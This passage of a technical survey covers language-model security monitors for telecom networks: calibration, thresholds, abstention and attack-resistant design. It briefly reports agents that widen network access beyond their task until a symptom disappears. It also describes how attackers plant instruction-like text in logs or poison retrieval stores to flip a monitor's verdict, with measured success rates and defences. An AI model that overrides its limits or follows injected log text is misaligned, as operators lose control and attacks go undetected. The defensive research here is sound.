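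Combining evidence before raising an alert can help more. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's systems, which produced about 415,000 events a day. Signature matching found 73% of the attacks, with 4,640 false alerts a day. Software that added up weak signals about linked people, devices and services found 71%, with 19 false alerts a day. It used no language model. The simulation recorded every log and identity perfectly, so Canale treats the positive results as best cases.

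### What a confidence score should mean

If confidence scores showed which alerts were doubtful, the monitor could act on the others and pass the doubtful ones to a person. This requires the scores to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the monitor is right. For example, nine in ten verdicts given with confidence 0.9 should be correct.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

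ECE = Σ (bin size / total) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Suppose a monitor gives 100 verdicts at confidence 0.95, of which 80 are right, and 100 at 0.65, of which 60 are right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) pairs ECE with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The monitor's Brier score is 0.21. Zero is best on both measures, but the Brier score also improves when a model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

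Operators can learn very little from a low ECE when attacks are rare. On the example network, a monitor that called every flow benign with confidence 0.99999 would have an ECE of zero and miss every attack. *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.02% for a system built on XGBoost and up to 7.67% for deep networks, on a public dataset of smart-device traffic. The XGBoost system's average confidence was 99.58%, so it must have been right on nearly every flow, which leaves little room for a gap between confidence and accuracy. Operators should therefore measure calibration separately on the flows that the monitor flags.

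Calibration also depends on the base rate. If attacks and harmless flows look the same as in the test and only their proportions change, then

live odds = test odds × (live base odds / test base odds)

If a monitor is well calibrated on a balanced test, a score of 0.99 there means the odds of an attack are 99 to 1. On the example network, the base odds are 1 to 99,999, so the same score means odds of about 1 to 1,000, or a 0.1% chance of attack.

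Training on rebalanced data has a similar effect. In *From Detection to Response*, Islam and Saha (2026) gave rare attacks extra weight and extra copies in training, removed some of the common traffic and kept the version of the model with the best F1. Together these steps raised their neural classifier's recall on one class from 0.3% to 97.6%. Islam and Saha assign predictions with confidence of 0.95 or more to "fully automated response". But rebalancing also raises the scores for rare attacks, so a score of 0.95 no longer means a 95% chance of being correct on ordinary traffic unless the builder corrects for it.

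### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Engineers get a confidence score from a language model by reading the probability it assigned to the word "attack" or "benign", prompting it for a numerical score, or running it several times and counting how often the answers agree.

Token probabilities cost nothing extra, but some suppliers don't reveal them. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, could obtain them for only one of their three models, GPT-4o. When it extracted facts such as the attacker's name from 350 threat reports, its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.13 and 0.28, depending on the kind of fact. Adding examples to the prompt made calibration worse for all four kinds, and fine-tuning made it worse for three. GPT-4o is an old model now, and extracting facts differs from judging traffic.

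Letting a model reason before it answers also makes the probability it assigns to its verdict a poor measure of confidence. Once it has written "the detection is malicious", the word "malicious" is almost certain to come next, whether or not the reasoning was sound. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike therefore trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and to estimate the chance that the verdict was right. They used alerts from Windows computers that analysts at a large security operations centre had labelled. Before training, the second model gave nearly everything a score of about 0.73, so no threshold could pick out the reliable verdicts. After training, it could identify 65% of the benign alerts with high confidence.

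Stated confidence scores can be just as uninformative. The small models that Canale fine-tuned gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because every training example had contained that number. Models without this training varied their scores, but they were often confidently wrong. In one run, software closed an alert whenever the model called it benign with confidence of at least 0.7. With Gemini 4, this cut false alerts from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 17 attacks this way. Canale then raised the threshold to 0.9 and stopped Flash-Lite from closing high-risk alerts. Flash-Lite still lost 11 attacks, and its false alerts rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

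A model can repeat the same mistake, so its answers can agree and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question from each model. On the science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which deals with agents, also calls agreement an unreliable confidence signal.

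The evidence from security tasks is mixed. One of the five agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested took a majority vote over several independent investigations, and like the others it missed at least 40% of the attacks. *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) reports better results for a detector that measures agreement between stages of its reasoning. Its ECE was 0.041, and its mean confidence was 0.91 when right and 0.73 when wrong, so many wrong answers could still pass a threshold of 0.7. Different stages may be less likely to share an error than repeated runs of one prompt, though no experiment cited here compares the two.

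Engineers can correct a badly calibrated score after training. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes several methods, including temperature scaling, which uses a single factor, fitted on labelled data, to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. This helps when the model is overconfident but ranks its answers well, though it can't help if the model gives every answer a score of 0.9.

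### Setting a threshold that lasts

A threshold turns the score into a decision. The basic rule is to choose it on labelled data not used in training, fix it, and measure the result on a third set. This keeps a threshold that happens to suit the data it was chosen on from looking better than it is, but it does not correct a poor tuning objective. Rehman and colleagues chose and tested their threshold on separate data, yet it flagged nearly every flow because they had tuned it for F1 on a sample with a high proportion of attacks.

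Thresholds can also become less accurate over time. Khanna and colleagues trained a model on eight weeks of alerts, set its thresholds on the next two weeks and tested it on the week after. They chose the threshold for closing benign alerts so that 98% of the closed alerts would be benign. In the test week only 90.8% were, so 9.2% of the closed alerts were malicious instead of the intended 2%. The threshold for malicious alerts achieved 98.9% against a target of 99%, so an operator who checked only that threshold would have missed the problem.

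Canale found similar drift in a conventional malware classifier. A threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another, although the classifier still ranked malware above harmless files almost perfectly. On 10 million flows a day, the larger increase would raise false alerts from 10,000 to 62,000. The daily number of alerts is easy to track without labels, so it makes a good early warning.

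Operators can also set thresholds based on the number of false alerts their analysts can handle. Canale set thresholds on three simulated networks to allow ten false alerts a day, then tested them on seven others. The best systems averaged close to ten, but each exceeded ten on two to four of the seven networks, so operators need to leave room for more false alerts than the target.

### Blocking, ignoring or asking

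A threshold chosen for accuracy or F1 ignores the fact that some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose the monitor suspects a phone of scanning the network. Blocking a harmless customer costs the operator €200 in complaints and lost business, missing a scan costs €50, and asking an analyst costs €5. If p is the probability that the phone really is scanning, the expected costs are:

- block: (1 − p) × €200
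- ignore: p × €50
- ask: €5, assuming the analyst gets it right

| Probability of a scan | Block | Ignore | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | €199.80 | €0.05 | €5 | Ignore |
| 0.50 | €100 | €25 | €5 | Ask |
| 0.90 | €20 | €45 | €5 | Ask |
| 0.99 | €2 | €49.50 | €5 | Block |

Ignoring is cheapest when the probability of a scan, p, is below 5/50 = 0.10, and blocking is cheapest when p is above 1 − 5/200 = 0.975. Between these values, the monitor should abstain and pass the case to a person. Even at a 90% chance of a scan, asking is cheaper than blocking, because asking costs €5, while a 10% risk of a €200 mistake costs €20 on average.

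If all the alerts on the example network were for scans, with p at about 0.001, blocking on every alert would cost about €20 million a day, asking about every alert would cost €500,000, and ignoring them all would cost €4,750. For a more serious attack, where a miss would cost €1 million, ignoring an alert with the same p has an expected cost of €1,000, far more than the €5 it costs to ask about it.

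The cost of a review can also change what the monitor should do. Khanna and colleagues estimate that a review takes about an hour, which might cost €50. At that price, asking for a review of a suspected scan would never be cheaper than ignoring it, so the monitor should block above p = 0.8 and ignore the rest. Waiting for more evidence is sometimes a fourth option. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because responding to every signal is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

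All of this depends on p being calibrated for live traffic. An uncorrected 0.99 from a balanced test would trigger a block, even though the correct value for live traffic might be 0.001.

Training can teach a model how to weigh missed attacks against false alarms without anyone writing that trade-off down as a policy. In Canale's reinforcement learning runs, a model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and lost 1 for closing a real one. Sending an alert to review earned 0.5 points if it was real and nothing if it was false. If p is the probability that an alert is real, closing it has the higher expected reward when 1 − 2p is more than 0.5p, or when p is below 0.4. After this training, the models closed between 43% and 86% of alerts from attack types they had not seen, up from 36% before. Canale suggests that the reward may have caused this but could not test it directly, because the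 models' stated confidence never changed.

### A guarantee for automated decisions

*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, August 2026) proposes a way to limit wrong automated answers without trusting the model's confidence. For each alert, the system either names one matching technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, or defers to an analyst.

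1. The model gives a probability to each attack technique. Software leaves out the benign option and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
2. Each technique gets a score of 1 minus its probability, so a low score means a good fit.
3. Software scores the correct technique for each of 200 labelled attack alerts and sorts the scores. For a 5% error target, the threshold is the 191st lowest.
4. For a new alert, software keeps every technique that scores at or below the threshold. If exactly one remains, the system names it. If several remain, or none, it defers.

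The system can name the wrong technique only if the correct one scored above the threshold, which happened in only about 5% of the labelled alerts. If new alerts resemble the labelled ones, the chance that the system answers and is wrong is therefore at most about 5%. This method is a form of conformal prediction, and it works even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

The 5% covers all attack alerts, including those the system defers. It is not the error rate among the answers it gives:

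wrong answers / all alerts = (share answered) × (error rate among answers)

A system can meet a target of wrong answers on at most 5% of all alerts by answering only 10% of them and getting half of those wrong, or by never answering. Li therefore adds a minimum share of alerts that the system must answer. With a minimum of 80%, at most 6.25% of the answers can be wrong. Li calls the rule for when to answer, together with the definition of a correct answer, a "decision contract". A system can lower its measured risk by deferring more alerts or accepting vaguer labels, even if the model hasn't improved.

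Li tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three public datasets at four error targets. In 65 of the 72 combinations, the share of wrong automated answers stayed within the target on all five random splits of the data. At the 5% target, the system named the correct technique for 83% of alerts on average and deferred 15%. About 3.6% of its answers were wrong on average. Gemma 2 met the 5% target on one dataset even though it answered only 10% of alerts and got 36% of those wrong.

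Relaxing the target did not always reduce deferrals. At a 20% target, correct answers fell to 75% because the threshold became so strict that many alerts had no qualifying technique.

Abstention helped weaker models, reducing the number of model and dataset pairs that exceeded the 5% target from six to two, out of 18. But XGBoost and another conventional classifier did about as well as the best language models when Li gave them the same abstention rule, so the benefit comes mainly from the rule.

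The task is much narrower than monitoring a network. Li removed all benign traffic, so the guarantee doesn't cover false alarms. Each dataset had only two or three techniques, out of more than 600 in the full catalogue, and the smallest left 26 alerts for testing. On a network with 100,000 alerts a day, deferring 15% would also create 500 to 750 hours of work a day, at the typical rate Li cites of 20 to 30 alerts an hour for an analyst.

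### Rare attacks and changing traffic

A system can meet a guarantee on its average error rate and still fail completely on one kind of attack. If 950 of 1,000 attack alerts are floods and 50 are password-guessing attacks, a system that names every flood correctly and every password attack wrongly still meets a target of at most 5% errors.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each type. At a 5% target, this needs at least 19 labelled examples of each type, and many more for a stable threshold, so it can't be done for a new attack that has no labelled examples. Separate guarantees may also mean more deferrals. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses the same three public datasets with benign traffic included. On two of them, the model often ranked the correct label only third or fourth out of five. The method had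 to keep large sets of candidate labels to include the correct one, and under Li's rule each of those cases would go to an analyst.

The guarantee also assumes that the labelled alerts and the future ones are interchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together. This assumption fails when customers install a new app, the operator changes its equipment or attackers switch methods. In eight tests, Li applied thresholds from one dataset to a different one. Wrong answers stayed under 5% in every test, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. In the worst case, the system deferred 95.7% of alerts. Analysts can at least see that failure because their queue fills up. A new attack that closely resembles a familiar one is more dangerous, since the system may confidently name the wrong technique instead of deferring.

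Analysts who see only the alerts the system was unsure about will miss the errors it makes on alerts it handles by itself. An operator also needs to have people label a random sample of the alerts handled automatically, then use recent labels to reset the threshold for deferring alerts to analysts. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true error rate among automated decisions is probably below 1%.

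## Protecting the monitor from input an attacker controls

The guarantees on automated decisions depend on new traffic resembling the labelled examples, and an attacker can deliberately make it differ. A language-model monitor has a further weakness, because the attacker can write some of the text it bases its verdict on. Web server logs record the addresses visitors request, and login logs record the usernames people type, and software may copy these fields into the model's prompt.

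A language model receives its instructions and data as one stretch of text and may treat some of the data as instructions, a failure known as prompt injection. An attacker can therefore change the model's verdict by placing text in a log. Conventional classifiers also take input from attackers, but only as numbers, so they don't fail in this way.

The monitor is exposed at three points:

- **Free text in logs**, such as web addresses, usernames and file names.
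- **The numerical shape of traffic.** The sender chooses the ports and packet sizes, so even a flow record with no free text is partly the attacker's work.
- **Stored examples** that a retrieval system adds to the prompt. Mitra, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticCyOps*, point out that a corrupted tool call fails once, while a corrupted memory entry can keep influencing later decisions.

### Filtering free text

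*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) measured how often hostile text in artificial log entries misled GPT-4o mini on three tasks, with and without simple defences.

| Defence | Classifying | Summarising | Recommending a response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Marking, and removal of suspicious phrases | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
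| Marking, and a fixed set of answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

Marking the fields gave most of the benefit for classification, the task closest to a monitor's. But the success rates are averages over several kinds of hostile text, some of which hardly ever worked, and an attacker would choose the kind that works best. Even when the output was constrained to a fixed set of answers, the most effective kind succeeded on 38% of summaries. Constraining the output can't prevent this, because the model reads the hostile text before it answers. These rates are for GPT-4o mini, an old model, and may be quite different for current ones.

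A separate filter can inspect log text before it reaches the monitor. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that uses a language model to decide whether a log entry merely describes an attack or contains instructions. The unprotected model recognised 25% of 200 hostile entries, and the filter raised this to 94.5%. It wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because each accepted entry needs three model calls in sequence, and the researchers rule out using the filter for immediate control. Putting a smaller model in front cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58%.

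The hostile texts behind the 94.5% came from general collections of harmful requests to chatbots. These are probably easier to spot in a log than text written to alter the monitor's verdict, so the filter may do worse against a real attacker. At 10 million records a day, the filter would also block about 10,000 harmless ones. Blocked records need to go to another detector or a person, because discarding them would hide the activity they recorded.

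Cleaning the telemetry may take less compute than asking a model to judge it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on agents that run IT systems, in which cleaning based on the telemetry's structure blocked attacks delivered through the telemetry without hurting normal performance.

### Screening the stored examples

If an outsider can write to the store from which a retrieval system takes its labelled flows, perhaps through a shared threat feed, the model may see attack records labelled as benign. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, screen the examples between retrieval and the prompt:

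1. Penalise an example whose similarity to the new flow is below 0.40.
2. Compare the example with the average record of each class. If the nearest class differs from the label, add a penalty of (distance to labelled class − distance to nearest class) / distance to labelled class.
3. Add a penalty for text that resembles instructions.
4. Multiply the total penalty by 0.3, subtract it from the example's retrieval score, and sort the examples again. The top five go to the model.

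The second step relies on flood records still looking like floods after an attacker relabels them as benign. If a record's distance is 8 from the average benign record and 2 from the average flood record, its penalty is (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75. The defence deletes nothing, so an unusual but correctly labelled record only moves down the list.

Apurba and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B, using 2,000 stored records and 499 flows from ten classes. The scores are F1 averaged over the classes and three runs.

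| False records added, relative to the store | F1 without defence | F1 with defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The paper reports "recovery" of 1.00 at 1% and 0.57 at 30%, measured against an undefended system with a clean store. Without the defence, the scores by the same measure were 0.98 and 0.62. The defence therefore made little difference up to 5% and was slightly harmful beyond that. Apurba and colleagues suggest that the new order pushed out useful honest examples.

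The detector was too weak to test the idea fairly. Its pooled false positive rate of 7.5% across ten classes implies that it mislabeled about two thirds of flows even with a clean store. XGBoost scored 0.68 on the same flows. In a separate clean test, the five retrieved examples included the correct class for only 19% of flows, and reordering the examples can't help much when the correct class is missing. Checking labels against the data might work better in a system with good retrieval.

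When a stored record contained hostile text, the number of examples mattered more than the screening. When one of five examples contained the text, it flipped between 0.6% and 2.4% of labels. When the only example contained it, it flipped 35% to 55%, and the screening had no other record to replace it with. With five examples, screening lowered F1 for three of the five kinds of text tested, in one case from 0.240 to 0.161.

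Screening takes about 5 milliseconds of the 1.9 seconds spent on each flow, so it adds little delay. But it isn't guaranteed to work, and it needs a clean copy of the store to calculate the class averages. An operator would do better to start by restricting who can add records and logging the source of each one. The same applies to rule libraries such as the one Islam and Dina built.

### Smoothing over changes in the numbers

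An attacker who never touches the text can still alter the traffic's measurements. Randomized smoothing limits the effect of small changes by classifying many slightly altered copies of a flow and taking the majority answer. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, adapts it as follows:

1. List the features that the sender controls directly, such as ports, packet sizes and TCP flags. Leave out those that depend on the server or the network.
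2. Fine-tune the model on each training flow plus two copies with random noise in the listed features.
3. For a new flow, classify 20 noisy copies to find the leading answer, then 200 more to estimate how often the model gives it.
4. Calculate a cautious lower limit, p, for that share. If p is above one half, give the answer. Otherwise abstain.

The answer comes with a radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise (0.25 in the main tests), and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If all 200 copies agree, p is 0.966 at 99.9% confidence, so Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.82 and R is about 0.456.

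The smoothed answer is guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the listed features whose total size is at most R. Total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, in scaled units. For example, changing each of 14 features by 0.05 gives a total size of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.187.

The table gives the share of flows that the smoothed model classified correctly with a large enough radius. The last column uses the radius needed to cover a change of 0.05 in every listed feature at once.

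| Dataset and model | Ordinary training, R ≥ 0.05 | Noise training, R ≥ 0.05 | Noise training, every feature changed by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, Llama 3 8B | 21% | 76% | 69% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 8B | 14% | 68% | 55% |
| HIKARI-2021, Llama 3 8B | 33% | 82% | 65% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 8B | 57% | 100% | 100% |

On a third dataset of traffic from smart devices, the same training gave only 4% and 10% at the smaller radius. Using four noisy copies of each flow instead of two raised these figures to 76% and 69%, but lowered Llama 3's result on CIC-IDS-2018 to 61%. Each network would therefore need its own tuning.

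Most of the gain comes from training on noise. Models that Li trained and tested with noise in every feature did worse than the traffic-aware version on CIC-IDS-2018 (57% and 64%) but much better with Llama 3 on HIKARI-2021 (99%). The main reason to limit the noise to features the attacker controls is that the guarantee then matches what the attacker can change.

Smoothing reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly where Li reports it, from about 84% to 82% for Llama 3 on CIC-IDS-2018, and the smoothed model abstained on 8% of flows. But it needs 220 model calls per flow, which is too slow for live traffic. A vote over 20 copies may be a useful compromise. In Li's tests with altered attacks, it cut the share that fooled the model from 16–19% to 8.6% on CIC-IDS-2018, and from 4–5% to under 2% on HIKARI-2021. However, the guarantees in the table don't come from a vote that small.

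The certified guarantee covers only small changes to the listed features, not hostile text or changes to other features. On the 0-to-1 scale that Li uses for TCP flags, switching one flag is a change of 1, more than twice the largest radius that can be certified at the main noise level. The guaranteed answer can also be wrong. When Li tested models on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, the models never abstained and were right a third of the time, no better than guessing among three classes.

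### Checking a report against the evidence

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) deals with a later stage, where a model investigates an intrusion and writes a report. The system watches a decoy cloud storage folder of fake financial files that no legitimate user has a reason to open. When someone opens it, an agent collects the related records and explains what happened.

The design separates fields that the cloud provider derives from the authenticated request, such as the time, source address and access key, from fields that the visitor supplies, such as file names. Software groups events into sessions using only the provider-derived fields, so an attacker can't influence the grouping through the fields they supply.

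The second rule is that every factual statement in the report must follow from the collected evidence. This covers any statement that names an identifier, time, file, event or quantity. The software puts only observed fields in the prompt, because a model given a blank "source address" field may invent an address.

Manivannan and Alharthi then checked the ten reports by hand and found no unsupported statements. The system fully reconstructed nine of the ten simulated intrusions. The tenth included a 20-minute pause, which the system treated as a break between two incidents. Ten reports are too few to show a low failure rate, and the researchers were scoring a system they had built.

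This check doesn't make the system resistant to prompt injection. An attacker's file name is a genuine observation, so a report can quote it accurately and still reach a wrong conclusion because of it. The check also doesn't catch omissions, and hostile text in Pandey and Bhujang's summarising test often led the model to leave out or play down the attack. Manivannan and Alharthi specify further protection, including length limits and a marked region for visitor-supplied text, but their prototype doesn't implement it. They sensibly propose testing this protection, once implemented, by putting instruction-like text in the visitor-supplied fields and recording whether the report still shows it as evidence, whether the model follows it, and whether the agent makes any unintended tool call.

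### A practical order of defence

The cheapest measures come first, because they reduce what the later ones have to handle.

1. **Drop free text the task doesn't need.** A flood detector needs counts and rates, not usernames. Removing text also keeps passwords and personal data away from the model. The numbers remain open to manipulation, and some attacks are visible only in the text.
2. **Validate and mark the remaining fields.** Software can check that a port is between 0 and 65535, limit the length of a username, and label each field as provider-derived or sender-supplied. A valid value can still mislead the model.
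3. **Keep instructions apart from data.** The instructions should be fixed, with log text and retrieved examples in a separate region marked as untrusted. The model may still ignore the boundary, as it did in 17.3% of Pandey and Bhujang's attempts.
4. **Deny the reading model any power to act.** It should return a verdict to other software, with a policy gate between that verdict and the network. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, treat the model as untrusted and give it read-only access with a limited number of queries. They also require any target it names to appear in the telemetry it saw, although their prototype checks this only after the run, and they did not test prompt injection. This step limits the damage from a false accusation, but an attacker who wants to be ignored needs only a verdict of "benign".
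5. **Retain an independent detector that reads no text.** Boosted trees can't follow instructions hidden in a log, so a disagreement with the language model is a useful warning. They have their own weakness, since altered traffic misled XGBoost more often than RoBERTa in Atif and Ali's test. When the trees raise an alert and the prompt contained sender-supplied text, the language model should not be able to close that alert on its own. This will cost analysts some time, and an attack that both detectors miss will still get through.

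## Letting the model act on the network

Once a monitor's verdicts trigger changes to the network, an attacker who controls some of the monitor's input can try to cause those changes with a false alarm. The damage from any false alarm, deliberate or not, depends largely on which response it triggers.

### Ranking responses by harm

| Response | Likely harm if the alarm is false | How to undo it |
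|---|---|---|
| Send an alert | An analyst loses a few minutes | Close the alert |
| Add a detection rule | Extra alerts, or lost traffic if the rule also blocks | Remove the rule |
| Limit one connection or phone | One customer gets slow service or none | Lift the limit, or let it expire |
| Isolate a piece of equipment | Everyone it serves may lose service | Reconnect it, then wait for devices to return |
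| Reconfigure the core | Every customer may lose service | Restore the old configuration, then wait for the whole network to recover |

The order can change with the target. Limiting one phone usually does little harm, but it may do much more if the phone belongs to a paramedic. Isolating a server may do almost no harm if a spare takes over its work.

Undoing a change doesn't always undo its effects. An engineer can lift a block in seconds, but calls may already have failed because of it. Setting each limit to expire after, say, ten minutes is an easy precaution, because a mistaken one ends even if nobody notices it.

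### How an action changes the monitor's data

In a closed loop, the monitor's next input includes the effects of its last action. If it blocks a harmless phone, the phone's traffic stops, just as an attacker's would, and the software may record a successful defence. If the phone keeps trying to reconnect, the monitor may classify the repeated attempts as a flooding attack and extend the block.

Some detectors could also flag the drop in traffic. *Generative AI for Next-Generation Intent-Based Networking in 6G* (Mekrache, 2026) describes one for 5G networks that learns the usual weekly pattern and flags unusually high or low volumes. It examines 12 consecutive readings at a time, so one abnormal reading can make it flag the normal ones on either side. Mekrache saw some false positives in testing and warns that they could trigger unnecessary corrective actions.

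The effect grows with the number of devices. For example, if a wrong action disconnects a million phones and each one retries every ten seconds until it reconnects, the core faces about 100,000 attempts a second when the operator reverses the action. If the core can register 5,000 phones a second, that is 20 times its capacity. Reconnecting everyone then takes at least 200 seconds, and longer if failed attempts use up capacity. A monitor that classifies this surge as an attack could block the phones that are trying to reconnect.

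Retraining can prolong the effects of a mistake. If the system blocks a legitimate service for a week and the anomaly detector then trains on that week's traffic, the service may look suspicious when it returns. Engineers can reduce these effects by giving the monitor a log of recent actions, making it wait before acting again on the same equipment, and leaving affected traffic out of the training data.

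### What automatic protection cost AT&T

At 2:42 a.m. on February 22, 2024, an AT&T employee added misconfigured equipment to the company's live network. Three minutes later, an automatic safeguard disconnected every device in the United States from AT&T's voice and 5G data services. The outage shows how widely an automatic response can disrupt service, although no language model was involved.

The FCC, the US communications regulator, found in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) that a second employee loaded the configuration change without the review by a colleague that AT&T's procedures required. Equipment further along lacked a control that would have stopped the error, so it passed the faulty traffic on. The network then entered "Protection Mode", which cuts connections to keep a failure from spreading to other systems.

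The outage affected more than 125 million registered devices. It blocked over 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls to 911, the US emergency number. Engineers took nearly two hours to reverse the change, but full service took at least 12 hours to return because all the devices tried to register again at once and overwhelmed the registration systems. AT&T restored the network for emergency services first, by 5:00 a.m. Registrations reached normal levels at 12:30 p.m., and some calls still failed after that.

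The FCC blames the outage on the configuration error and on missing reviews, tests and controls, and does not call Protection Mode a mistake. Without Protection Mode, the error might have damaged other systems, though the FCC doesn't estimate how badly. But it did find that AT&T had failed to prepare for the surge of registrations that follows such a shutdown.

An operator that automates intrusion response should therefore test the recovery as well as the response. It should judge recovery by how long customers take to get service back, which in this case was about six times as long as reversing the change took. The national outage began three minutes after the change, so an analyst who could step in only afterwards would have had little chance to prevent it.

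### Agents in an operator's 5G core

The most detailed public account of language models acting in a large operator's core comes from Willem Berroubache, a security architect at Orange Innovation, part of the French operator Orange. The July 2026 article, InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, describes a system that handles an unusual event in four steps:

1. An Isolation Forest scores the telemetry. This anomaly detector repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to samples that soon end up on their own. Only samples above a threshold reach the language models.
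2. A triage agent classifies the event, using information that another agent retrieves about the equipment, its customers and recent incidents.
3. If the pattern is new, one agent writes a detection rule for it while another proposes a way to contain the threat.
4. A reviewer agent submits each proposal to a fixed policy. The result is to execute it, reject it, or escalate it to an analyst with the agents' reasoning attached.

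Each agent has a narrow job, and its instructions, tools, output format and conditions for escalation fit on one page. The policy runs in Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that applies written rules to structured data. Engineers keep the rules under version control and can test them like any other code. Berroubache strongly advises against putting safety rules in the reviewer's prompt, where a language model would interpret them each time.

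A second program, Kyverno, checks changes to the cloud platform the software runs on. One of its sample rules rejects network policies that would admit traffic from any source. Berroubache describes a common failure in which an agent asked to fix a connection problem widens access in this way until the symptom disappears. A limit on lost traffic would not prevent such a change, because it disconnects nobody.

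Berroubache reports these results:

- The average times to detect and respond to incidents each fell by about 40%.
- The agents generated more than 80 detection rules, which passed the reviewer and which people spot-checked.
- The human work needed for a new rule fell from about three hours to fifteen minutes.

The figures come from an internal benchmark and the operator's own incident records, with the operator's previous system as the baseline. The time saved per rule is plausible, since language models draft text quickly. The article doesn't say how many incidents, false alarms, or wrong actions by the system there were. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the faster responses were also good ones, because a mistaken block would still count as a fast response.

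The tolerance for false alarms may also be too loose. A sample message to an agent in the article calls for a rule with a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. The message is an illustration and doesn't specify what the rate is measured on. If the rate applied to every flow on a network with 10 million flows a day, one such rule could raise up to 50,000 false alerts daily.

#### Production system or rollout?

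A month earlier, Berroubache had described a similar system in a post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source cloud projects. The post, CNCF (2026), names Orange, which the InfoQ article does not, but the system is almost certainly the same. Both accounts draw on the same conference talk and describe the same protocols between agents, the same weekly retraining of an Isolation Forest, the same two policy programs and the same three outcomes for a proposal. They divide the work among the agents somewhat differently.

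The CNCF and InfoQ accounts also differ on how far the project has got. According to CNCF, the system was in active development with a rollout under way, and shorter detection and response times were still a goal. InfoQ calls it a "current production pattern with measured outcomes". Both could be true if Orange measured the results in the early internal deployments that InfoQ mentions, while the wider rollout continued. In that case, the 40% is a promising result from an internal evaluation, but it is too early to treat it as settled performance across an operator's whole network.

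### Working through the sample policy

The InfoQ article includes sample code for the policy, with separate limits for three types of action. Impact means the share of customer traffic an action could affect if it goes wrong.

| Action | Maximum impact | Minimum confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a detection rule | 0.5% | 0.7 |
| Contain a threat | 0.2% | 0.9 |
| Change a configuration | 0.3% | 0.8 |

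The code applies its checks in this order and stops at the first that fits:

1. Reject a configuration change that the reviewer has not validated.
2. Escalate any action on a listed sensitive element, such as a particular gateway.
3. Reject an action whose impact exceeds the limit for its type.
4. Execute an action that is within the impact limit, meets the minimum confidence and is reversible.
5. Escalate everything else.

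For containment, this gives the following results:

| Reported impact | Reported confidence | Target and action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | Ordinary element, reversible | Execute |
| 0.1% | 0.85 | Ordinary element, reversible | Escalate |
| 0.3% | 0.95 | Ordinary element, reversible | Reject |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | Listed sensitive element | Escalate |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | Ordinary element, not reversible | Escalate |

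Escalating by default is sound, because an unfamiliar type of action or a missing number goes to a person instead of taking effect. The third row is more doubtful, because Berroubache describes sending actions above the impact limit to an analyst, but the sample code rejects them. Escalation is the safer reading, since a large attack may need a large response, and if the software rejects that response without telling anyone, the attack continues.

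The limit also applies to each action separately. For an operator with 10 million customers who all use the network equally, 0.2% of traffic comes from 20,000 people. Ten actions that each affect a different 0.15% would all pass, but together they would affect 1.5%, or 150,000 people. The sample has no limit on the total, so an operator would need to add one, for example by counting all the actions still in force toward it.

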